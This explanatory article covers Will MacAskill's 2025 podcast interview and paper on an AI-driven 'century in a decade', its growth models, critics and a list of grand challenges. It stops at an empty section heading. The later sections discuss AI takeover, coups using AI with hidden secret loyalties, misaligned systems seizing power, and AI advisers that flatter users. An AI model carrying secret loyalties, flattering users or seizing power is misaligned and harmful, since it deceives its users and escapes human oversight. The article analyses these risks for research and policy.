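# Will MacAskill's 2025 ForeCast interview on "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion"

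## The interview, the paper and the idea of a compressed century

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" is an interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill, released on 18 March 2025 and lasting 1 hour 51 minutes. It is an episode of *ForeCast*, the podcast of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could cope with extremely fast progress in artificial intelligence. The interview is about MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which Forethought had published on 11 March and which appeared as a preprint in June. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in about ten years. They say this pace would force many hard decisions on society, and that how to handle the danger from AI systems with the wrong goals is only one of them. They add that some of these decisions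 cannot wait until better AI can help. The account of the argument here follows the paper.

MacAskill's co-author, Fin Moorhouse, is the podcast's main host, according to Forethought's *Re-introducing ForeCast*. Forethought's page for this episode names the guest but not the interviewer. Moorhouse previously worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Longview Philanthropy, according to Forethought's *Fin Moorhouse*, and used to co-host another show, Hear This Idea.

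MacAskill is one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He also co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. In 2022 he was an associate professor at Oxford and was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, a book on the claims of future generations (80,000 Hours, 2022). By early 2025 he was a researcher at Forethought, working on what he calls "AGI preparedness".

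Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all the cognitive work that humans can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every cognitive domain. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capabilities that takes AI's total thinking power far past humanity's. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. If that task fails, misaligned systems could disempower humanity, which is called an AI takeover. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote the paper to argue against the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment.

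### MacAskill's change of mind

MacAskill came to this subject late, having once doubted that the present is an especially important moment in history, a question effective altruists call the "hinge of history" debate. He expressed that doubt in an article that he dated to 2017. Rob Wiblin reminded him of it in a separate interview for 80,000 Hours, recorded on 7 February 2025. MacAskill's reasons were what people often call the outside view. A person could live at any time, so living at the decisive one would be a remarkable coincidence. Technological progress had also kept a stable pace for a hundred years, and the natural forecast was that it would continue at that pace.

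Taking the inside view instead means working out what drives a change and where those drivers lead if they continue. The two views sometimes conflict. MacAskill's example was the coronavirus in January and February 2020, when anyone who took the exponential growth in infections seriously could see that the longer trends of ordinary life were about to break.

He told Wiblin that he had since kept an informal score between the two ways of reasoning, and that the inside view had done better on the pandemic, the date of a vaccine, solar power and the scaling of AI. The evidence about AI had also changed, since researchers now had benchmarks for whether a model can do machine-learning research, and models were doing fairly well on them. He also expected unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years, because investment is taking AI from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large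 one, which can happen only once. MacAskill therefore took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years.

The scorecard is weak evidence on its own. MacAskill chose the cases himself in hindsight, and a list of famous successes leaves out the confident inside-view forecasts that failed. He said he wished he had kept score more formally. He also volunteered that superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, do not share many of his current views. The investment argument seems stronger to the extent that it addresses the outside view on its own terms, by giving a specific reason why this decade should differ from others. It does not show that the extra progress will be enough to reach AGI.

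### The last hundred years in ten

To convey what such a change would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine everything new that appeared between 1925 and 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. Their examples include the structure of DNA, the theory of computation, penicillin, jet aircraft, oral contraceptives and the internet, as well as political movements and ideas such as decolonisation, second-wave feminism, fascism and Maoism.

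In the compressed century, an event that took place *t* years after the start of 1925 takes place *t*/10 years after it, and every interval shrinks to a tenth of its length. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925, and people first walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The number of transistors on a chip grows a millionfold in four years. The Second World War begins and ends within about seven months. Thirty newly independent states with written constitutions appear within a year.

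The sharpest examples involve nuclear weapons. In the compressed timeline, the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Nuclear close calls happen more than once a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba, takes place in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to dissuade his captain, who wrongly believes that war has broken out, from firing a nuclear torpedo.

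MacAskill and Moorhouse support the example with testimony from Robert F. Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations. He later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have led to a quite different course, "filled with far more risks". His hypothetical deadline is close to the 31 hours of the compressed version. The remark is one participant's judgement about something that did not happen. It supports the claim that less time leads to more dangerous choices, but does not show how large the effect would be.

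The same exercise can be applied to the future. The reader pictures the technology of 2125, assuming that progress continues at roughly the pace of the last century, and then imagines it all arriving within ten years. MacAskill suggested to 80,000 Hours that even this might be too modest, and that many centuries' or a thousand years' worth of development might fit into the decade. He gave the example of a medieval king who has to replace bows and arrows with atomic weapons while coming to terms with the news that he descended from monkeys.

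### Why the mismatch matters more than the speed

Taken literally, the first version of the thought experiment would pose no problem. If everything ran ten times faster, including human thought, speech and clocks, Kennedy's advisers could fit thirteen days of deliberation into their 31 hours, and the crisis would presumably end as it did. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that uniform acceleration would make the same events happen sooner without changing the path of history. MacAskill told Wiblin that it is a philosophical question whether such a speed-up would even be a meaningful difference.

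Problems arise when some things don't speed up with the rest. Suppose technology moves at *k* times its old pace and human deliberation at *h* times. People can then do *h*/*k* as much thinking about each new development as before. If both speed up equally, this amount doesn't change. If technology alone speeds up tenfold, it falls to one tenth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's second version of the experiment illustrates that ratio. The period from 1925 to 2025 still lasts a century and includes the same technological change, but everyone is awake for only 1 hour 40 minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. People have less time to understand what is new and more pressure to act on it, so serious mistakes become more likely.

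The second version is also more coherent, because it speeds up only the technology and leaves human processes at their old pace. In the first, decolonisation and feminism accelerate along with aircraft and computers, although such movements consist largely of people persuading one another, organising and growing up. Much of that history should take as long as it did before if people themselves don't speed up.

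Institutions are also slow to adapt, because many of them follow a fixed calendar. If technology advanced ten times faster, one four-year presidential term would cover forty years of technical change. It would be as if a president who took office in 1925, before anyone had flown nonstop across the Pacific, were still in office in 1965 and had to deal with hydrogen bombs and reconnaissance satellites. Learning by trial and error would suffer too, because if a law's faults took ten years to appear, a century's worth of technical change would have happened by then.

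The tenfold speed-up is an average, and MacAskill said the most important difference between the thought experiment and the likely future is that progress would be uneven across fields. Fields that advance through reasoning, simulation or the study of existing data, above all mathematics and computer science, could move very quickly, while fields that need slow experiments would lag. He gave the example of an ideal trial of how early diet affects life expectancy, which would take seventy years however clever the researchers were. AI might invent thousands of promising drugs, but each would still need human trials and regulatory approval. The strain on an institution would therefore depend on its field. Authorities would have time to think during a slow experiment, but a sudden influx of candidate drugs could overwhelm the office that has to assess them.

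MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that faster progress brings distinctive problems, mainly because human decision-making would struggle to keep up. They explicitly decline to claim that it is worse than slower progress. MacAskill's personal view goes further. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects the pace to be too fast and recommends slowing the intelligence explosion down. He also said that economic growth of about 10 per cent a year, far above recent rates, seems good to him.

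### How far AI advice could speed up decisions

The AI that accelerates science could also accelerate government by drafting briefing papers, forecasting the effects of each option and looking for terms that both sides of a dispute would accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but they still expect the speed of human brains and the timetables of institutions to hold good decision-making back.

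They give no figure for how much AI help would be enough, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea. Suppose that AI does a share *p* of the work behind a decision instantly, and that the rest takes as long as before. The whole decision then goes 1/(1 − *p*) times faster. If AI does half the work, the speed only doubles. To match a tenfold acceleration of technology, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work, and to match MacAskill's thousand years in a decade, 99 per cent. In the Cuban case, a tenfold acceleration would leave people 31 of the original 312 hours to read the advice, argue about it, make up their minds and wait for Moscow to do the same.

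Companies may get closer to this than governments. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that firms might switch quite quickly from human to AI management, whereas governments face data privacy and procurement rules, and doubts about whether giving political power to an AI would be legitimate. Wiblin asked whether Congress could work in shifts around the clock. MacAskill thought this might add some working time but not nearly enough, and he agreed that Congress would probably take too long even to adopt the plan. He could also imagine a political workforce ten or a hundred times larger, in which people mostly manage AI systems and spot-check their work, but he did not expect this to happen.

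Some delays have little to do with a lack of analysis. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence would not necessarily speed this up dramatically. Politicians may also ignore good advice. They could already listen to impartial experts, but they choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and ideological fit, and they may dislike a superintelligent adviser's conclusions even when those are correct.

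Institutions can speed up, though, and the compressed century itself contains some evidence of this. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all take shape in less than eight of its months, or under seven years of real time, after a world war had persuaded governments that the old arrangements were inadequate. People cut procedures short under enough pressure, and an intelligence explosion that everyone could see might create that pressure. MacAskill worries partly that people will not see it. He told Wiblin that people do not know this is coming, and that he would feel much better about the world if they took even a significant chance of it seriously.

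The fastest way to close the gap would be to let AI make the decisions, but then somebody has to judge whether those decisions are good. Forethought returned to this problem in September 2026, when its *Follow our research* listed a new ForeCast episode, "Should We Hand Off the Most Important Decisions to AI?", with the philosophy writer Matthew Adelstein. According to Forethought's summary, one of the episode's topics is whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate philosophy beyond one's own level. Forecasts are easier to judge than advice about what a society should value, because events will confirm or refute them. A government that wanted to keep pace would have to take much of the advice about values on trust, and whether the AI deserved that trust would depend on its alignment.

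## The argument that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade

Governments will face that choice only if the acceleration happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, provided developers keep scaling up AI and do not collectively agree to slow down. Their case comes down to four premises:

Premise 1: AI research effort is growing far faster than human research effort.

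Premise 2: AI research effort will reach parity with human research effort, probably within two decades and possibly much sooner.

Premise 3: AI research effort will keep growing rapidly for about ten years after parity.

Premise 4: A large enough rise in research effort greatly speeds up technological progress.

AI research effort is all the research-relevant thinking that AI systems do, measured by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. At parity, AI contributes as much as doubling the human research workforce would. The decade in question starts soon after parity, not in 2025, and the extra research could take a few years to turn into technology.

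### Twenty-five times a year against 4 per cent

A company can run more AI researchers if each copy of a model becomes cheaper to run or if it has more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing in early 2025, estimated that running costs fall about tenfold a year. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for its GPT-3.5 model to process a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Less than three years later, a model that scored better cost about $0.04 for the same number of tokens. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these two trends mean that companies could run about 25 times as many copies of equal ability each year as the year before. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4 per cent a year.

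On these figures, they describe AI research effort as growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort. A 25-fold annual rise is an increase of 2,400 per cent, which is 600 times the 4 per cent annual growth in human research effort. This ratio compares growth rates, so it does not mean that AI does 600 times as much research as people do, or that technology will advance 600 times faster. It also depends on how one expresses growth. At these rates, AI research effort doubles about every two and a half months and human research effort about every 18 years, so comparing how often each doubles gives a ratio of about 80.

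The gap matters because AI research effort could go from negligible to dominant within a few years. If AI did a thousandth as much research as humanity, hardly anyone would notice its effect on science. If its effort then grew 25-fold a year, it would do more than half as much research as humanity after two years and about fourteen times as much after three.

Most of the 25-fold yearly growth in the AI population comes from the tenfold fall in running costs, which is less secure than it looks. Sellers can cut prices by accepting lower margins as well as by running models more efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse find some theoretical support for the figure in the growth of effective training compute, which is the physical computation used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Physical computation was growing by a factor of 4.5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor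 of 3, so effective training compute was growing more than tenfold. In the paper's main text, each doubling of effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. But in a footnote they derive a weaker relation, in which halving the cost takes four times the effective training compute. A tenfold rise would then cut costs only about threefold, and the AI population would grow about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold. That is still far above 4 per cent, so the premise holds. The estimate also leaves out some gains that would raise it, such as improvements made after the main training run and the option of running smarter models instead of more copies.

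In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticised an older version of the idea, in which AI's own intelligence rises rapidly. He cited a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. This objection is weaker against MacAskill's argument, because the 25-fold figure refers to the number of copies at a fixed level of ability. The chess and Go results also depend on the choice of scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a linear gain in rating points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning.

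### Matching human researchers

Running many copies of a model is of little use if the model cannot do research. In early 2025, the best evidence that models would soon be able to do research came from benchmarks. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions, but 18 months later the best models outscored PhD-level experts. AI systems also matched experts on machine-learning problems with a time limit of up to about four hours. The length of the machine-learning tasks that leading models could generally complete was doubling roughly every seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that, on a naive extrapolation, AI would be able to complete many month-long tasks in three to six years.

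The obvious objection is that doing well on benchmarks is not the same as doing research. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that benchmarks measure progress in methods, which people mistake for progress in applications. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but the exam overemphasises subject knowledge and neglects practical skills that are harder to test. MacAskill and Moorhouse largely accept this point. Real researchers have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that there are huge incentives to close the gap between benchmarks and research, which is true but gives little indication of when anyone will close it.

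Progress since then has been faster than the seven-month trend. *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog that models the measurements of the AI evaluator METR, listed task lengths of 394 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 870 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came 56 days later. With a seven-month doubling time, task lengths would have risen by about a fifth over that period. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and the blog's analysis found that the jump was within normal variation. Newer models have since replaced both.

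Long tasks outside benchmarks are harder to judge. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, that students often write simple operating systems, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that the experiment adds to growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. This concession is notable because Narayanan co-wrote the piece. However, it concerns endurance on a task that somebody else has specified, and parity also requires AI to find the tasks worth doing.

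### Growth after parity and the software feedback loop

If AI reached parity and then stopped improving, the world would gain one extra research workforce but would not see an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument therefore depends on AI continuing to improve. They expected the largest training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before power supply and other constraints stopped them, probably well within a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two scenarios for the ten years after parity.

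| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No growth | 2× a year (1,000× in total) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5× a year (10,000×) | 5× a year (10 million×) |
| Inference compute | 2× a year (1,000×) | 2.5× a year (10,000×) |
| AI research effort | 5× a year (about 10 million×) | 25× a year (about 100 trillion×) |

The scenarios differ partly because only the aggressive one includes a software feedback loop, in which AI finds better algorithms, data and training techniques, which yield better AI, which finds further improvements, all without more hardware. Such a loop may not sustain itself. The Xerox 914, the first commercially successful plain-paper copier, saved trips to the library for researchers, including some who were designing photocopiers. This was technically a feedback loop, but it died out almost at once. Rapid and sustained progress requires that doubling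 research input at least doubles software performance, many times in a row.

The threshold follows from a simple model in which each doubling of cumulative research effort yields *r* doublings of software efficiency, and doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, the pace stays constant. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If *r* is ½, each takes twice as long, so progress keeps slowing. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates for several kinds of software that generally put *r* above 1. They conclude that there is a roughly even chance of accelerating progress.

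AI software seems to have plenty of room to improve. By one rough estimate, language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people do, based on the computation a human brain performs by adulthood. The feedback loop of AI improving AI must still level off eventually, and nobody knows how soon.

Hardware may stop it much earlier. Past software gains came while researchers were also getting more and better computers, so the estimates may count progress that needed extra experiments as the result of extra thinking. As with government decisions, the part of the work that cannot speed up then limits the whole, a point that Thorstad makes about self-improving AI in general. In AI research, that part might be running large experiments on scarce chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite interviews on how researchers wait for experiments from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends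 in AI.

Some improvements also need data from outside the laboratory. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discussed self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which have to fail in real conditions before their developers can fix them. Collecting examples of these failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. If many skills are like this, a feedback loop inside a data centre would produce superb AI programmers and mathematicians well before it produced competent all-round AI scientists.

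Thorstad also objects to projecting any rapid growth forward. A well-known 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. His objection applies most clearly to the aggressive scenario, in which AI research effort keeps growing at its early-2025 rate for a decade.

The main argument does not depend on the loop. Even in the conservative scenario, where the loop fails and training runs stop growing, AI research effort rises ten million-fold.

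### From research effort to technology

Ten million times the research effort would not bring ten million times the progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. In the "fishing out" effect, researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. In the "stepping on toes" effect, people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Their model, which comes from the economics of growth, combines the two:

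growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is the number of effective researchers and α is a constant. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" sets λ at 0.75, so that a hundred times as many researchers work only about thirty times as fast. It sets β at 2.4, so that doubling the level of technology makes the next 1 per cent improvement about five times as hard. Both values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that the world's number of effective researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while technology kept advancing at roughly the same rate.

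When the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, technology settles into growth of 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. A century at that rate multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5. To make progress ten times faster straight away, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40 per cent a year, or 29-fold over the decade, for a total rise of about 620-fold. If effort climbs smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double roughly every year.

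MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the conservative scenario would bring more than three hundred years of progress in the decade. Solving the equation directly gives about 280 years, but the difference doesn't affect the argument because both figures are well over a century.

The model so far treats research as pure thought, but chemists also need laboratories, and drug trials have to wait for patients. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" accepts that such limits will slow progress but argues that they won't prevent a century of progress in a decade. One reason is that overall progress is an average, so fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while high-energy physics stood still. Abundant AI labour could also reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the remaining experiments.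 Companies could move human workers into running experiments under AI direction, and later use robots.

They put a number on the physical constraint too. Labour accounts for about 70 per cent of spending on research and development, so a revised model gives thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3. If the physical inputs do not grow at all, the required rise in thinking goes from about 620-fold to roughly 7,000-fold. The authors round this up generously to 10,000, a thousandth of what the conservative scenario supplies. (Their text at one point gives that scenario as ten billion-fold, but their table has ten million.)

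This reply depends heavily on the form of the equation. In the revised model, enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. In a footnote that credits the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable model, in which AI does the easily divided work first and further researchers add less and less. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort, so multiplying effort by ten million raises annual growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent, even with no fishing out. They admit that under this model the case "no longer seems clear".

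If effort rises fivefold each year, the conservative scenario gives only about seventy years of progress. The 19.6 per cent growth rate is reached only at the end of the decade, and the average is about 10.6 per cent. The aggressive scenario would still give about 130 years, though fishing out (new ideas becoming harder to find) would reduce both figures. The argument therefore depends mainly on how far thinking can substitute for experiments, and adding more AI researchers does not settle that.

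The appeal to averages also has a problem. The model is estimated from total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Theorems add very little to that measure. A footnote acknowledges that a sector may shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive, as farming did. A century of progress in mathematics and computing might therefore be an intellectual upheaval without amounting to a century of progress by the model's measure.

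Physical limits on progress may ease. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the technology explosion to set off an industrial explosion, in which robots and AI replace human labour and factories build more factories. If an automated factory takes two years to copy itself and three-quarters of factories are copying themselves at any time, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. They think peak growth could be much faster, since fruit flies can double their total mass in under a week, though they acknowledge that factories, unlike flies, need planning permission. The industrial explosion would supply laboratories, power and chips, but people would have to help build the first capable robots, so it would do little to relieve a shortage of equipment at the start of the decade.

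### Slow adoption and the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities advance fast, because companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. For example, almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect capabilities to stop advancing, but they doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems are largely external. They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

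This objection is strong against forecasts of sudden economic growth but weaker against MacAskill and Moorhouse's concern, because some inventions change the world before most people adopt them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), from Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, makes this point about attackers, who can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption.

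Economic figures up to the spring of 2026 fitted the slower view. In the same essay, from May of that year, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the writer Derek Thompson, who had observed that economic growth was average, that unemployment was below 5 per cent, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable to automation. A century of progress in a decade would mean total factor productivity growing by about 12.5 per cent a year, which would be hard to miss in such figures. But the forecast is about the decade after parity, so these figures cannot refute it, especially as it allows for a lag of a few years. It would count against the forecast if AI could do nearly all research work and productivity growth had still not risen several years later.

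## The grand challenges besides misaligned AI

If a century of technology arrives in a decade, people will have to make a century's worth of decisions about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important of these developments grand challenges and group them under ten headings: AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, power-concentrating mechanisms, value lock-in mechanisms, AI agents and digital minds, space governance, new competitive pressures, epistemic disruption (changes in how well people reason, alone and together), abundance, and unknown unknowns.

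### What counts as a grand challenge

A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an exact definition. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent of a certain range. The bottom of the range is immediate, painless human extinction. The top is a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together to produce the best outcome. In symbols, the condition is:

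|EV(one way of handling it) − EV(another way)| ÷ (V(best) − V(extinction)) ≥ 0.001

V is the value of an outcome, and EV is expected value, which weights each outcome by the probability an ideal observer would give it at the time. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" gives the example of a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1 per cent of all resources. If the seizure would lower V by 1 per cent of the range, the technology counts as a grand challenge as long as good decisions could make the seizure ten percentage points less likely.

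The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Losing 1 per cent of resources would not qualify. A stable world dictatorship arguably wouldn't either if a revolution could still overthrow it but almost certainly wouldn't, because humanity would technically keep its potential. Both can be grand challenges. The definition of a grand challenge also works for somebody who cares only about the next few decades, since they can apply it to the value of those decades.

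This flexibility has a drawback, because different theories of value produce different lists. Somebody who cares about the next few decades would include a war that killed a billion people, even if the world then recovered completely. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think that spacecraft could reach about 10 billion galaxies, and for somebody who measures value on that scale, the same war might fall far below the 0.1 per cent threshold. Nobody can calculate either end of the range anyway. The threshold clarifies what MacAskill and Moorhouse mean by "important", but it cannot settle whether a particular item belongs on the list.

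Abundance is on the list because the definition is based on how much good handling matters, so a missed benefit counts as much as an equal harm. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that challenges can be found in a similar way, by picturing a future after AGI that people would feel really good about and working backwards to the ways we could miss it. Technology has raised average incomes by about 1 per cent a year over the last century, so another century's worth of progress at that rate would multiply them by about 2.7, and robot labour could add much more. But most of the gain might go to a few owners, or governments might block it. Richer societies also tend to spend more on safety and fight fewer wars, so early wealth could reduce some of the other dangers.

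Unknown unknowns fit the definition badly, since nobody can estimate how much depends on a development nobody has imagined, so the heading serves as a warning that the list is incomplete. MacAskill and Moorhouse include them because even a careful forecaster in 1925 would have missed many of the century's main developments. New ideas about ethics or consciousness could also overturn the rest of the list.

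### Rulers who no longer need people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If AI systems loyal to the ruler replaced them, that check would disappear. Automated forces could also make coups easier, because whoever controls the software controls the army. That person might be an insider at the company that built it, a foreign hacker or a leader already in office. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that cyberattacks would be especially tempting because a successful attacker gains the enemy's weapons instead of just disabling them.

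Power could also concentrate without any violence. If machines do most of the work, most income goes to the owners of capital and land, and other people can no longer catch up by working hard. Gaps between countries could widen too. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that starts slightly ahead of an otherwise identical rival keeps the same proportional lead, but if the growth rate itself keeps rising, the lead grows. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" gives a toy model in which the leader's economy is e^((t+1)²) and the rival's is e^(t²), so the ratio is e^(2t+1). The leader's economy is about 20 times as large at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2. Real growth may not follow such a curve for long, but the model shows how a country could come to dominate a rival on the same growth path just by starting slightly ahead.

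The next worry is lock-in, in which particular values, rulers or institutions become entrenched for a very long time. Regimes usually change because supporters waver and successors have ideas of their own. A regime with a perfectly loyal AI model could save a copy and keep replacing its workforce with new copies of that model. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to constitutions and scriptures, which have helped institutions survive for centuries partly because people could copy them unchanged. AI could also monitor a whole population for dissent. In a February 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, the economist Sam Hammond discussed why perfect enforcement of existing laws would be effectively totalitarian.

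A month after the MacAskill interview, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) analysed the danger of a sudden seizure of power in *AI-enabled coups*. According to Forethought's summary of that work, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to stage such a coup, and it could happen even in an established democracy. A coup would be easier if leaders made an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, if somebody built hard-to-detect secret loyalties into AI systems, or if a few people gained exclusive access to AI that surpasses top experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several parties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

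All of this assumes that a ruler can make AI reliably loyal, which is the ruler's version of the alignment problem. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human who attempted such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. This is a good reason to doubt that the plotter would stay in power, but it makes the attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

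AI might also fail to lock in a regime. Constitutions often survive because judges reinterpret them, so the regime changes while the text stays the same. A saved AI model is harder to reinterpret because it applies the rules itself. But it would still face situations its makers had not foreseen, and they could not be sure what it would do.

### Cheaper weapons and reasons to strike first

Better technology can make mass destruction cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main examples are engineered diseases, which would take less money and expertise to make, and swarms of small autonomous drones, which already cost far less to build and operate than to defend against. Industrial growth could also multiply the weapons that countries already have. The destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that today's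 nuclear arsenals are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but that arsenals many times larger could well cause one.

New technology can also give governments reasons to use weapons they already own. A country with highly effective missile defence could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. A rival that expected the defence might attack before it was finished, so even defensive technology could start a war. A leading power might also go to war while it was still ahead, or a country falling behind might attack before the gap grew too wide.

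Waste heat limits even peaceful industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, their waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 25°C. That would take an enormous industrial explosion, so this problem is distant compared with the weapons.

But the world's destructive power peaked in the 1980s while its economy kept growing, which suggests that arsenals depend more on political decisions than on industrial capacity. Technology can also protect people, for example through ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, stocks of protective equipment and systems that track new diseases. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this but still expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years, though they don't say by how much. Their view is plausible at least for biological attacks, because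 defences have to reach many buildings before they help, while an attacker may need to succeed only once.

Nearly all major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons. Arms control might reduce the danger if they could verify that others were keeping to an agreement, but they struggle to do this. In April 2026, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discussed on Forethought's podcast how automated inspectors might confirm compliance without revealing confidential information. They also considered whether such tools are more likely to help people cooperate or collude. A government would have to trust the software as much as it now has to trust human inspectors, and it would have good reason to suspect software from a rival.

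### Persuasion, distrust and forecasting

AI could give anybody the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers, even to support a false claim. Persuasion is well funded, since advertisers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year online. The opposite danger is that people learn that a machine can argue for anything and stop listening to arguments. Many already distrust genuine photographs because they know fakes exist. This would do harm even if AI persuaded nobody, because people would also ignore its good advice.

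There was little evidence that AI could be irresistibly persuasive when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper. They cite Hackenburg and colleagues (2024), who found that each tenfold increase in a language model's size made its political messages more persuasive by about the same small amount. The leading models wrote only marginally more persuasive text than people did.

Conversation may persuade people more than a single message does. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), which MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite, short dialogues with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in various conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggested that the effect came mainly from the model's ability to produce relevant facts. This is encouraging because liars have fewer real facts to draw on, but a skilled propagandist can still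 mislead people by selecting true ones. The method also cannot reach people who refuse to talk to the model.

AI could earn trust through forecasting, because its predictions can be checked against what happens. In early 2025 expert human forecasters still did better than the best language models, but MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that AI could overtake them and build a strong track record. They suggest that this trust might extend to more controversial subjects, although a good record on elections or inflation is only weak evidence of good judgement about ethics.

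"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that AI will probably improve people's reasoning overall, partly because users will prefer honest and reliable models and competition will reward the companies that make them. This claim about competition is the weakest part of the argument, because the paper also warns about AI advisers that flatter users and confirm what they already believe, and a company could do well by selling those.

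### Minds that companies can copy

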